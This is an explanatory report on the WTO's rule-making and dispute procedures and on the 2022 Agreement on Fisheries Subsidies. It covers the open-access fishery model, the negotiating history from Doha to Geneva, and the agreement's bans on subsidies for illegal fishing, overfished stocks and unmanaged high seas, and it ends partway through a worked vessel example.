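# The WTO as an environmental rule-maker: fisheries subsidies, environmental goods and the question of AI safety rules

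## How the WTO makes rules and how subsidies deplete fish stocks

Governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to agree rules for trade among themselves and settle disputes about those rules. It began work in Geneva in 1995 and took over the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty under which governments had been cutting tariffs, or taxes on imports. Its members are governments and a few customs territories that run their own trade policy, such as Hong Kong. In remarks reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *WTO Launched Study on Future of World Trade*, DJ Nordquist, a deputy head of the WTO, said that it has 166 members, that none has ever left, and that about 72% of world trade in goods still runs on its terms.

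Most WTO rules limit what a government may do to foreign goods and the firms that sell them. Members have twice tried to write rules with an environmental purpose. In June 2022 they adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies (the 2022 Agreement), which bans some government support for fishing and has been in force since September 2025. A smaller group tried to abolish tariffs on environmental goods such as solar panels, but its talks collapsed in December 2016. Both efforts depended on the same procedures for making and enforcing rules, as would any attempt to add rules relevant to AI safety to the trading system.

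### How members decide

The WTO's founding treaty is the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, signed in Marrakesh in April 1994 and usually called the Marrakesh Agreement. Its preamble lists protecting the environment among the system's aims but creates no specific obligations. The treaty sets up two main bodies, and every member sits in both. The Ministerial Conference meets at least once every two years and can decide any matter under the organisation's multilateral agreements. The General Council does the Conference's work between those meetings. A secretariat under a Director-General supports both bodies, but only the members can make rules.

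WTO members make rules by consensus. Under Article IX, a proposal passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so a delegation that stays silent or stays away in effect agrees. If consensus fails, the same article allows a vote, with one vote per member and a simple majority for ordinary decisions, but members almost never vote. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes a current disagreement about the legal effect of this practice. Australia argues that voting is already lawful and that each member's veto rests on practice alone. The African, Caribbean and Pacific states and the African Group reply that three-quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule.

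New obligations need agreement in the Ministerial Conference and then acceptance by individual governments. Any member may propose an amendment to the Conference, which has at least 90 days to agree by consensus to send the text to governments. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of members can send it. Each government then decides at home whether to be bound and, if so, deposits a document called an instrument of acceptance. Under Article X:3, an amendment that changes rights and obligations takes effect once two-thirds of members have accepted it, which at 166 members means 111. It binds only members that have accepted it, and those that accept later are bound from the day they do so. The Conference's only means of pressing holdouts is to declare, by a three-fourths majority, an amendment so important that any member not accepting it in time may leave the WTO or stay only with the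 Conference's consent.

Other kinds of change have other thresholds, and the differences matter for anyone planning a new kind of rule.

| Change | Agreement it needs | Members it binds |
|---|---|---|
| New obligations in the agreements on goods | Acceptance by two-thirds of members | Those that accept |
| Amendments to those agreements that leave rights and obligations as they are | Acceptance by two-thirds of members | All |
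| A change to the consensus rule, the amendment rules or the most-favoured-nation rule | Acceptance by every member | All |
| A binding interpretation of an existing text | Three-fourths of members | All |
| Adding a deal among some members to the WTO's rulebook | Consensus, with no vote as a fallback | The parties to the deal |

The 2022 Agreement followed the two-thirds route. Ministers adopted it in June 2022, and the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* overview records that it entered into force on 15 September 2025, when enough members had deposited their acceptances. Lee and Reinert (2026), in *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsides*, count it as only the WTO's second new agreement, after one on customs procedures in 2013. A government that dislikes a proposed rule can therefore object before adoption and stop it for everybody, or let the text pass and never accept it. The second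 course attracts far less blame, and for a rule about subsidies it may serve a heavy subsidiser just as well.

The last row of the table covers plurilateral agreements, which are deals among only some members. The Marrakesh Agreement lets the Ministerial Conference add one to Annex 4, the list of plurilateral agreements inside the WTO, "exclusively by consensus", so members outside a deal can veto it even though it would place no duty on them. For example, 66 members have concluded the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. Naidu reports that its backers asked the General Council to add it to Annex 4 in February 2025 and again in December 2025, and failed both times. The participants now apply it through interim arrangements, whose legal footing inside the WTO is uncertain.

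Several governments want to loosen this rule. Argentina would require any member that objects to give written reasons citing a vital national interest, and the United States would let a deal run outside the WTO for some years before its parties seek to bring it in. Naidu works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, many of which defend the veto. But the central legal point is in the treaty itself. A change to the Annex 4 rule takes effect only when every member accepts it, including those that would lose their veto. Reform has also made little progress. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which the trade specialists Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe maintain, records broad support for preserving consensus and disagreement on most details of reform. A day of talks on reform at the March 2026 Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, produced no meaningful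 outcome. The General Council met for two days in October 2026 and took no concrete decision on reform or anything else, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Equal tariffs and specific subsidies

The rest of this report relies on two older trade rules. The first, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule in Article I of the GATT, requires a member to give every other member the best tariff treatment it gives any country. Suppose Japan cuts its tariff on German wind turbines from 5% to zero. It must then apply the zero rate to turbines from all other members, whether or not they have cut anything in return. The main exceptions are free-trade areas, customs unions and special preferences for developing countries. Because members outside a small-group tariff deal benefit without cutting their own tariffs, the governments negotiating it tend to wait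 until the participants account for a large enough share of world trade, known as a critical mass, before they let it take effect.

Subsidies raise the free-rider problem in a different form. A government can at least aim a tariff cut at the goods its partners sell, but when it stops subsidizing its own fleet, it cannot choose who catches the fish left in the water.

The second piece is the definition of a subsidy in the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement), which is reproduced in the *WTO* collection of the US government's Trade Compliance Center. Under Article 1, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government or public body, or some form of income or price support, that confers a benefit on the recipient. Financial contributions include grants, loans, equity stakes, loan guarantees, taxes that the state would normally collect but does not, and goods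 or services that it provides, except general infrastructure. A payment also counts if a government directs a private body to make it.

The SCM Agreement's bans and remedies apply to such a subsidy only if it is also specific, meaning that the government limits it to certain firms, industries or regions. Under Article 2, a subsidy is specific if the law restricts it to named enterprises or industries. It is not specific if the law sets neutral economic criteria, such as the number of employees, and every firm that meets them qualifies automatically. A programme that looks open on paper can still be specific in practice. To decide this, investigators may consider whether only a few firms use it, whether one industry takes a disproportionate share, and how officials have used their discretion. They must also take into account how diversified the economy is, since almost any programme will have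 few users in an economy with few industries.

In fishing, the specificity test matters most for fuel subsidies. A grant to build trawlers is specific, and so is a diesel tax exemption that covers only fishing boats. A diesel exemption for all commercial users falls outside the definition, even though it lowers a vessel owner's costs by the same amount. Lee and Reinert recount that a draft of the 2022 Agreement would have covered fuel subsidies to fishing even where they were not specific, but the final text dropped those words.

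### Disputes without a working court of appeal

A member that thinks another has broken the rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can ask for a panel, a small group of experts who hear the case and write a report. The members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, then adopt the report, which makes it binding. In subsidy cases, the SCM Agreement requires them to do this within 30 days unless one of the parties appeals or there is a consensus against the report, which the winning side would have to join.

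Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that should have seven members, three of whom hear each case, as METI's *ISSUES CONCERNING THE WTO APPELLATE BODY*, a Japanese trade ministry paper, explains. Appointments require consensus among WTO members, and the United States has withheld it since 2017. The drafters thus made it almost impossible to block the adoption of reports but allowed any one WTO member to block appointments. On 11 December 2019 the number of sitting members fell below the three needed to hear a case. The European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) says that from that date the WTO "no longer guarantees access to a binding, two-tier" dispute settlement system. The last member's term ended in 2020.

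A government that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the ruling never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Appeals in 25 disputes were waiting at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a panel found that bonus tax credits for domestic content under the US Inflation Reduction Act broke three WTO agreements, including the SCM Agreement. The United States appealed. It also blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time at the Dispute Settlement Body meeting of 24 February, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). Indonesia also appealed into the void, against a ruling on its raw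 materials, after the EU had offered it a substitute form of appeal, according to the European Union's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026).

The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacant seats. The United States refused again. It complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Some members have set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals, but only in disputes between participants.

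Governments still use the lower tier. They opened 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on US duties, and China and Türkiye asked for more time to settle a case in which the panel had already reported. A panel report evidently still has some value in bargaining. But a losing government willing to accept the criticism can keep the report from becoming binding, in a fishing case as in any other.

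### Why a subsidy leaves fewer fish

The case for restricting these subsidies rests on a simple 1950s model of an open-access fishery, which anyone may enter. The biologist Milner Schaefer developed the part about fish, and the economist H. Scott Gordon developed the part about money. *Bioeconomic Models*, a technical text from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets out both.

Let X be the stock in tonnes and K the stock that the water would support with no fishing. A small stock grows at a rate r per year, and growth slows to nothing as the stock nears K. Let E be fishing effort, measured for instance in days at sea, and let q be the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Then:

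- natural growth = rX(1 − X/K)
- catch = qEX
- profit = pqEX − cE = (pqX − c)E

Here p is the price of a tonne of fish and c is the cost of a unit of effort. That cost includes what the owner and crew could have earned elsewhere, so they still make an ordinary living when profit is zero.

While the term in brackets is positive, fishing pays better than other work and more boats come. Each new boat lowers the stock and with it everyone's catch per day, but its owner bears only a sliver of that loss and has no reason to stop. Entry ends when pqX = c, which gives a stock of

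X = c/(pq).

For the stock to hold steady there, the catch must equal natural growth. Setting qEX equal to rX(1 − X/K) and dividing by qX gives the effort:

E = (r/q)(1 − X/K).

In the first formula, the number of fish left in the sea under open access depends on the cost of catching them (c) and their price (p), not on biology. A subsidy that lowers c lowers the stock in proportion, and price support also lowers the stock by raising p.

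Suppose a fishery has K = 100,000 tonnes, r = 0.4, q = 0.00001, a price of 1,000 dollars a tonne and a cost of 500 dollars per unit of effort. Under open access, the stock settles at 500/(1,000 × 0.00001) = 50,000 tonnes. Effort is 40,000 × (1 − 0.5) = 20,000 units, and the catch is 10,000 tonnes a year. If the government pays 200 dollars towards each unit of effort, the fisher's cost falls to 300 dollars. For comparison, the table also shows how a single owner would maximise profit from the whole fishery. In this model, that owner uses exactly half the effort of open access.

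| | Single owner, no subsidy | Open access, no subsidy | Open access, subsidy of 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (tonnes) | 75,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Effort (units) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Catch (tonnes a year) | 7,500 | 10,000 | 8,400 |
| Profit of the fleet (dollars) | 2.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Public cost (dollars) | 0 | 0 | 5.6 million |

The subsidy increases fishing by 40% and reduces the fish stock by 40%, so the catch falls by 16%. The fishers it was meant to help end up no better off, because newcomers arrive until the profit is gone. Fishing now uses $14 million worth of boats, fuel and labour to land $8.4 million worth of fish, and taxpayers cover the difference.

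The example's starting point favours the argument. Without the subsidy, the stock is at half K, the level that yields the largest sustainable catch, so any further effort must reduce the catch. If the cost is 800 dollars instead, the unsubsidised stock settles at 80,000 tonnes, with a catch of 6,400. The same subsidy then reduces the stock to 60,000 tonnes but raises the catch to 9,600. The public money still produces no lasting profit, but a government that wants more fish landed would get them. Some developing countries with lightly fished waters are in something like this position.

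The model also assumes that prices, technology and the capacity of the sea stay constant, that the stock responds at once to fishing, and that the species does not interact with others. FAO lists these simplifications and adds that q changes as gear improves. The model's prediction that open access will not wipe out the stock holds only if the remaining fish can still breed in sufficient numbers. In FAO's example of a fleet that adjusts gradually, boats enter and leave in waves and the fishery takes about 50 years to settle.

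The most important omission for trade rules is fisheries management. Suppose an authority limits the single-owner fishery in the table to 7,500 tonnes a year and 10,000 units of effort, and enforces both limits. The subsidy then moves 2 million dollars a year from taxpayers to vessel owners but does no further harm to the stock. Governments with strict quotas use this argument against blanket bans, and it is correct as long as the limits stay in place and are enforced. But the subsidy raises the profit on each unit of effort from 250 to 450 dollars, so owners gain more from cheating and from lobbying for a higher quota. On the high seas, and in many coastal waters, no authority is strong enough to maintain and enforce such limits.

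### The sums involved and the state of the stocks

The usual estimate of world fishing subsidies, 35.4 billion dollars for 2018, comes from *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* by Mallory, Sumaila and colleagues (2019). They class 22.2 billion of this, or 63%, as capacity-enhancing, meaning that it makes fishing cheaper or more profitable, as the 200 dollars does in the example. Campaigners and many negotiators call these subsidies harmful. China, the European Union, the United States and South Korea are among the five largest subsidisers.

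The team assembled this estimate after a long search for data, and it is now eight years old. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, publishes lower totals, in large part because it covers fewer countries and relies on what their governments report. "Harmful" describes the type of payment, so a fuel rebate counts as harmful even where a quota limits the catch. The 22.2 billion is therefore money that could deplete stocks, and an unknown share of it goes to fleets that good management already restrains.

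Fish supply 17% of the animal protein that people eat, and as much as half in some Asian and African countries. Lee and Reinert cite the FAO's 2024 report for the finding that just under 40% of stocks are overfished to unsustainable levels. That figure is a share of stocks, not tonnes, so a small stock counts as much as a huge one. It also doesn't measure how much of the damage subsidies caused, since open access depletes fish even without subsidies. The model does establish the direction of the effect: where nobody controls the catch, paying people to fish leaves fewer fish than there would otherwise be.

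## The fisheries talks from Doha in 2001 to Geneva in 2022

In 2001 WTO members agreed to negotiate rules on fishing subsidies, and in 2005 they agreed that these rules should ban subsidies that enlarge fleets. The agreement they adopted in June 2022 does not include that ban. It covers subsidies linked to illegal fishing, to the fishing of overfished stocks and to fishing in a small part of the high seas. It will lapse unless members add the missing rules by a deadline or decide to keep the agreement without them.

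### Why governments took fish to a trade body

The FAO had the fisheries expertise, but it could not make a government stop subsidizing its fleet. Guglya's *Could the WTO Save the Oceans?* gives the WTO's dispute system, then still strong, as the main reason for taking the issue there. A WTO ruling bound the government that lost, whereas fisheries management plans were close to voluntary. The trading system also had long experience of writing subsidy rules.

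The WTO's existing subsidy rules were poorly suited to fishing. Under the SCM Agreement, a government can challenge most subsidies only by showing harm to its trade, such as lower prices or lost sales. In April 2002 eight governments, including Australia, Chile, Iceland, New Zealand and the United States, argued that this test does not capture the main damage. When a subsidised fleet depletes a shared stock, the other fleets that rely on it have fewer fish to catch, even if they sell in different markets. Guglya suggests that such difficulties may explain why no government had challenged a fishing subsidy before a WTO panel.

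Members first discussed fisheries subsidies in the WTO's Committee on Trade and Environment, which could only make recommendations, according to the American Society of International Law's *Ongoing WTO Negotiations on Fisheries Subsidies*. Two positions formed there in the late 1990s. Iceland argued that any subsidy, whether it cuts costs or props up prices, increases fishing and worsens the overuse of a shared resource. Japan blamed poor fisheries management and wanted modest rules aimed only at subsidies with proven harmful effects, an argument that persisted throughout the talks.

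### From Doha to the 2007 draft

Iceland's side became known as the "Friends of Fish" and included Peru and Norway as well as the five countries named above. The group tried to open negotiations at the 1999 Ministerial Conference in Seattle, which collapsed for reasons unrelated to fisheries. At Doha in 2001, ministers launched a broad round of trade talks. They instructed negotiators to "clarify and improve WTO disciplines on fisheries subsidies", taking into account the sector's importance to developing countries, but did not commit to banning any subsidies.

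The United States pushed for more in 2003, when it proposed two groups of subsidies, as Lee and Reinert recount. The rules would treat "red light" subsidies as causing overfishing or overcapacity, which means a fleet able to catch more fish than the stock can sustain. They would presume "amber light" subsidies harmful unless the subsidizing government showed otherwise.

At the 2005 Hong Kong conference, ministers changed the goal of the talks, calling for the "prohibition of certain forms of fisheries subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and over-fishing". In the same text, they made special and differential treatment an integral part of the talks. The WTO uses this term for exemptions, longer deadlines and help for developing countries. The two instructions conflict when a developing country has a large fleet or wants one.

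In May 2007 the United States proposed banning every subsidy that benefits the catching of wild fish at sea, with limited exceptions, according to USTR's *U.S. Fish Subsidies Proposal* (2007), a summary from the US Trade Representative's office. The chair of the talks, Guillermo Valles Galmés of Uruguay, chose a list instead. Raja (2007), in *WTO Rules text curbs fisheries subsidies, tightens AD rules*, quotes the eight kinds of subsidy that his draft of 30 November 2007 would have banned:

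- building, buying, repairing or modernising vessels
- transferring vessels to other countries
- operating costs, including fuel, bait, crew and insurance
- port facilities used mainly for sea fishing
- income support for people and firms that fish
- price support for their catch
- passing on to a fleet the fishing rights that its government has bought in another country's waters
- any support for a vessel engaged in illegal, unreported or unregulated (IUU) fishing

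A separate clause banned subsidies that affect stocks in an "unequivocally overfished condition", a term the draft left undefined.

A government could use the exceptions only if it ran a fisheries management system with regular stock assessments and review by FAO experts, according to *Tackling subsidised fishing*, an analysis from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Only support for small-scale fishing was exempt from this condition. The bans did not apply to the least developed countries, and other developing countries could still subsidise ports, incomes and prices. The draft also presumed that any subsidy a government had not reported to the WTO was illegal until that government proved otherwise. The 2022 Agreement contains neither the FAO review nor this presumption.

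Valles Galmés warned members that each would find things in the draft they "dislike intensely", and they did. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan wanted to keep subsidising port and processing facilities, and wanted rich countries to be allowed to support small boats too. The EU thought the bans too broad. It and South Korea both subsidised fuel for fishing vessels (MercoPress, 2007). Brazil, India and China objected to the conditions on developing countries' exemptions, and some members feared that powerful fishing nations would take control of the FAO review. Small island states, many of which rely partly on fees from foreign fleets, were largely satisfied, because the draft did not count a government's payment for access to their waters as a subsidy. But they wanted more freedom to build and run larger boats.

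None of this was unusual for a first draft, and the Friends of Fish and environmental groups welcomed it. The draft's other difficulty was that fisheries subsidies shared a negotiating group, and a 93-page document, with the rules on anti-dumping duties, which governments impose on imports sold below their normal price. The chair's text would have allowed the United States some use of "zeroing", a way of calculating these duties that ignores export sales above the normal price and so makes the duty larger. The Appellate Body had repeatedly ruled against zeroing, but leading members of the US Congress said they could not accept a Doha deal without it.

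The fisheries talks then stalled along with the wider round. Saving Seafood reported only "incremental" progress at an April meeting under a later chair, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago. Members never had to accept or reject the fish text, so nobody can say whether it would have failed alone. Two of its ideas survived, the limit to specific subsidies and the separate ban for overfished stocks. Guglya traces both to the 2007 draft.

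### A deadline from the United Nations

In 2015 UN members adopted the Sustainable Development Goals. Target 14.6 called on them, by 2020, to prohibit certain subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, eliminate subsidies that contribute to IUU fishing, and introduce no new ones. It also named the WTO talks and repeated that developing countries should receive special treatment there. The fisheries talks now had a deadline and a source of political pressure outside the Doha round. The target treated IUU fishing, which had been one item among eight in 2007, separately and used stricter wording for it ("eliminate") than for overcapacity ("certain forms").

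WTO ministers failed to conclude a deal at Buenos Aires in December 2017. They instead adopted the UN wording as their mandate and set the next Ministerial Conference, due in 2019, as the deadline. Many participants blamed India for the failure. A Pacific campaign group defended India in Loop PNG's *PANG welcomes Trade Ministers' decision*, arguing that rich fishing nations were using conservation to "kick away the ladder" from countries that had yet to build fleets.

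Members also disagreed about how to limit subsidies. Some wanted a list of banned subsidies, and others wanted to ban only those shown to harm stocks. A third proposal was to cap each member's total subsidy spending. Guglya observes that members must agree on lists and caps in advance, while a harm test leaves the decision about what is illegal to later disputes. Relying on disputes became a serious drawback once the Appellate Body stopped working.

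In June 2019, China proposed capping some subsidies and cutting them gradually, with no immediate ban, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Under a cap, a country that already spends heavily may keep much of its spending, depending on how negotiators set the starting level.

By then China's status as a developing country was itself in dispute. Hopewell's *The Impact of China's Trade Policies on Global Development* explains that the WTO has no definition of a developing country and members designate themselves. In 2007 China had made much the same complaint about the exemptions as Brazil and India, but it was now the world's largest fishing subsidiser. In December 2018 the US ambassador to the WTO called the fish talks a test case for dealing with China (Fortnam 2018, *Shea*). China's ambassador still asked for special treatment in July 2020, and the United States and others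 resisted, SeafoodSource reported in *China's demand for special status a sticking point*. In a summary for the Wilson Center, Hopewell argues that China's subsidies harm other developing countries most and that China has been blocking stronger rules.

### The drafts of Santiago Wills

Santiago Wills, Colombia's ambassador, became chair of the talks in November 2019. Members considered a draft in December 2020, as the UN deadline passed, and in May 2021 Wills published a draft, the first made public since 2007. Guglya thinks the long secrecy did damage because fisheries specialists outside the talks could not follow or correct the work. A revision in June removed the time limit on developing countries' exemption for small-scale fishing close to shore. Trade ministers discussed the text in July but did not agree on it.

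Wills sent a nearly complete draft to ministers on 24 November 2021. Its main ban listed nine types of subsidy presumed to cause overcapacity or overfishing, including those for vessels, equipment, fuel, wages and fishing beyond a country's own waters. Article 5.1.1 let a government keep any of them if it "demonstrates that measures are implemented" to maintain the stocks at a sustainable level. Wills called this a "hybrid" of the list and the effects test. It combined the ban sought by the Friends of Fish with an exemption based on Japan's old argument about management.

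The exemption was very valuable to governments with stock assessments and quotas, but others saw it as special treatment for rich countries. Kanth (2021) made the same criticism in *Draft Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies undermines UN SDG 14.6* and reported two other disputes. One concerned a provision in the draft that denied most special treatment on overcapacity to any developing country with 10% or more of the world's marine catch, a threshold only China met. The other concerned a US request for a duty to report vessels suspected of using forced labour, which China said fell outside the mandate.

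The conference meant to settle these points was due in June 2020, but COVID-19 forced its postponement. New travel restrictions then stopped the rescheduled meeting four days before the start. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted work until May 2022, according to *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, an IISD guide (Irschlinger and Tipping, 2023).

India was the most persistent opponent of the draft. It wanted developing countries to be able to keep subsidising fishing for 25 years in their exclusive economic zones (EEZs), the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing. It proposed a 25-year ban on subsidies for countries that fish in distant waters. It also wanted the rules to cover fuel tax breaks open to all industries, which rich countries use extensively.

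Sengupta (2022), in *Special and Differential Treatment takes a beating*, an analysis for the campaign group Third World Network, gives the figures behind India's position. India has about a quarter of the world's fishers but 4.5% of the catch. In 2014–15 it spent about $15 on each fisher, against $4,956 in the United States and $8,385 in Japan. These figures support a claim about fairness, but spending per fisher is a poor measure of harm because fish stocks respond to total fishing effort, however many people share the money.

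### What ministers received and what they adopted

Wills issued his last draft on 10 June 2022, two days before the conference opened in Geneva. It offered developing countries an exemption from the overcapacity ban in their EEZs for at most seven years, or until 2030. Countries would be exempt for as long as they caught no more than 0.8% of the world total. Poor, small-scale fishers working close to shore would also be exempt. The least developed countries would be exempt from the overcapacity ban but not from the bans on subsidies for IUU fishing and for fishing overfished stocks.

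Sengupta accused Wills of removing brackets, which mark disputed words, from passages that members still disputed. Unlike some groups that spoke for small fishers, the International Collective in Support of Fishworkers (ICSF) did not reject the result. ICSF's *A Review of the Draft Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022) welcomed the permanent exemption for small boats, but the group wanted bottom trawling excluded from it and more time for developing countries to end subsidies to IUU fishing.

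The table compares this draft with the 17 June text, which Kanth (2022) reproduces in *WTO Fisheries Subsidies Agreement may take time for ratification*.

| Subject | Draft of 10 June | Adopted text of 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies to vessels found to be IUU fishing | Ban | Ban |
| Subsidies for fishing overfished stocks | Ban, except where measures aim to rebuild the stock | Same |
| Subsidies that add to overcapacity or overfishing | Ban, with an exemption for well-managed stocks | No ban |
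| Fishing on high seas that no regional fisheries body manages | Ban | Ban |
| Developing countries' grace period for the first two bans | Two years, for poor, small-scale fishers within 12 nautical miles | Two years, for all subsidised fishing within the EEZ |
| Fuel subsidies open to all industries | A duty to report them where possible | No mention |
| Expiry | None | After four years, unless comprehensive rules follow or the General Council decides otherwise |

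The conference was due to run from 12 to 15 June. Ministers had to divide their time between fish, vaccine patents, food security and electronic commerce. Alice Tipping, who led IISD's fisheries team, was waiting outside the closed doors. She recalls in IISD's *A Global Deal to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Subsidies* that ministers discussed fish early in the week and again on Wednesday the 15th, without progress either time.

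India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, had refused the draft. He said countries that exploit the high seas and other states' waters "should own the responsibility for the damage they have caused". Mongabay's *WTO finally nets deal curbing fisheries subsidies* (2022) reports that no country had changed its position by the third day. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, announced a fund to help developing countries carry out the agreement, but India still refused the draft.

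Ministers extended the conference and spent two nights in small-group talks. On Thursday night they considered a new proposal to drop the overcapacity ban and let the whole agreement expire if they failed to replace the ban. They adopted the proposal early on Friday, 17 June.

Lee and Reinert attribute the loss of the ban to some developing countries' objections over special treatment. That seems right about the immediate cause, but the large subsidisers also benefited. India had objected above all to an exemption for countries that could prove good management, and without the ban those countries no longer had to prove it. Sengupta, who had attacked the draft days earlier, complained in Down To Earth's *Draft fisheries subsidies agreement will negatively impact developing nations* that deleting the ban gave rich and poor subsidisers the same "blanket freedom".

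Ministers had several reasons to accept the reduced deal. The core wording on overfished stocks had been free of brackets since November. The WTO had not concluded an agreement among all its members since 2013, and a collapse of the fisheries talks threatened the rest of the week's business. The expiry clause set a date by which members had to finish the work, so governments that wanted the larger ban could accept a smaller deal without appearing to give up on the ban. The clause also gave governments that distrusted the deal a way out.

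### A rescue or an unbalanced deal

Tipping calls the agreement a first step that "it was vitally important to take", because "the politics wouldn't bear" the full package. Claire Nouvian of Bloom, a French marine conservation group, told the press the text was flawed but a huge advance. The fisheries economist Rashid Sumaila, who helped produce the usual estimate of world fishing subsidies, called the missing ban a major weakness but thought complete failure might have finished the WTO.

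The opposing case rests partly on how the text was drafted and approved. In the South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), Naidu writes that only a limited group of members attended the final drafting in "Room D". Those present approved the text after last-minute changes, and applauded. The closing plenary soon followed, and delegates received printed copies only as they left at dawn. Developing countries later asked for a legal check of the wording, a normal step before governments sign a treaty, but others refused for fear of reopening the deal.

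Both accounts come from interested parties. IISD advised negotiators throughout and worked closely with the Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigned for a deal, while the South Centre represents developing countries. The accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because IISD also describes small meetings and a text in doubt until the last moment, though it adds that the full membership had to approve the result.

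The critics' case on substance is mixed. The Buenos Aires mandate called for a ban on subsidies that cause overcapacity, but the agreement contains no such ban. The rule that replaced it covers only the high seas outside the regional bodies' reach, where there is little fishing. In the last days of the talks, however, developing countries got their grace period widened from a strip of coastal water to the whole EEZ. They had asked for that area, but for five to seven years rather than two.

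The complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Any of the 164 members could have stopped the agreement by objecting in the plenary. But a delegation that had been outside Room D would have had to object before dawn to a text it had not yet seen in print, and block the WTO's first such deal in nearly a decade.

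## The three subsidy bans and who decides when they apply

Each of the 2022 Agreement's three bans depends on facts about fishing. The drafters left the fact-finding to the governments and regional fisheries bodies (RFMOs) that already police fishing and assess stocks, rather than to the WTO. States use RFMOs to jointly manage fishing in a sea area or for a species. Once a government or RFMO makes the relevant finding, the subsidising government has to stop paying the subsidy.

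| Ban | What triggers it | Who decides | When subsidies may continue or resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUU fishing (Article 3) | A final finding against a vessel or its operator | Coastal state, flag state or regional body | After the sanction or listing ends |
| Overfished stocks (Article 4) | Recognition that the stock is overfished | Coastal state or regional body | While measures to rebuild the stock are in place |
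| Unmanaged high seas (Article 5) | Fishing outside the authority of any coastal state or regional body | Nobody: the ban applies automatically | Once a regional body takes responsibility for the area and species |

### What the agreement covers

The agreement covers only specific subsidies, as the SCM Agreement defines them, so it does not cover a fuel tax exemption open to every industry. Article 1 further limits the rules to subsidies for catching wild fish at sea and for work at sea that supports the catch, such as refuelling boats or processing fish on board. The rules do not cover fish farms, inland fishing or factories on shore. "Fish" means all living marine resources, which Irschlinger and Tipping take to include plants, reptiles and mammals. The rules apply to the government that pays the subsidy, whatever flag the vessel flies, so a government cannot avoid them by having its fleet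 register abroad.

Under a footnote, payments from one government to another for access to its waters do not count as subsidies. This exclusion matters a good deal to fleets that fish far from home. The Mercatus Center's *A WTO Deal on Fisheries Subsidies Should Require Transparency in Access Agreements* reports that the EU typically pays 75% of the cost of such agreements for its vessels, which makes some unprofitable fishing viable. In 2021 several Spanish vessels left Senegal's waters because they could not find fish. The exclusion also protects the countries that sell access. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *World Trade Organization Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies National Interest Analysis* (2023) notes that these payments support Pacific island economies and help them manage their fisheries.

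The footnote covers only the payment between governments. If the government that buys the fishing rights then passes them to its own fleet for less than it paid, another member could argue that the discount is itself a subsidy. The 2007 draft explicitly banned this practice, but the 2022 text does not mention it.

### Findings of illegal fishing

Article 3 bans subsidies to any vessel or operator engaged in illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, and to any vessel that supports it at sea. The agreement takes its definition of IUU fishing from a 2001 FAO plan. The New Zealand analysis gives three examples: fishing in another state's waters without permission, failing to report a catch or misreporting it, and breaking the rules of a regional body.

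A coastal state can make a finding about fishing in its own waters. A flag state, the country where a vessel is registered, can make one about its vessels anywhere. A regional body can make one for the areas and species it manages. The agreement gives them no powers beyond those they already have under the law of the sea.

According to Irschlinger and Tipping, negotiators spent much of the talks on how far a subsidising government should have to defer to somebody else's finding. Flag states face no conditions at all. Regional bodies must follow their own procedures and international law, and give timely notice. The strictest conditions apply to coastal states, whose findings will often cost another country's fleet money. For its finding to stop a subsidy, a coastal state must:

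1. base the finding on relevant facts
2. tell the flag state promptly that it has detained the vessel or opened an investigation, and tell the subsidising government too if it knows which one that is
3. give both governments a chance to exchange information before it decides
4. notify both of the final finding and of any sanction, including how long it lasts

The coastal state may set the deadline and form for the exchange in step 3, so the other governments cannot delay the case by not replying. It must also report the finding to the WTO's new Committee on Fisheries Subsidies, which gives the subsidising government another way to learn of it. If the coastal state misses a step, the finding has no effect on the subsidy, but the state's fine or licence ban still stands under its own law.

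### A vessel with three governments

Suppose a trawler flies the flag of country A and receives 600,000 dollars a year in fuel subsidies from country B. Country C catches it fishing in C's waters without a licence. C detains the vessel, informs A and B, and gives them 30 days to send information. It then finds that the vessel fished illegally, fines the owner 400,000 dollars and bars the vessel from its waters for 18 months. The regional body for the area puts the vessel on its IUU list for 30 months from the same date.

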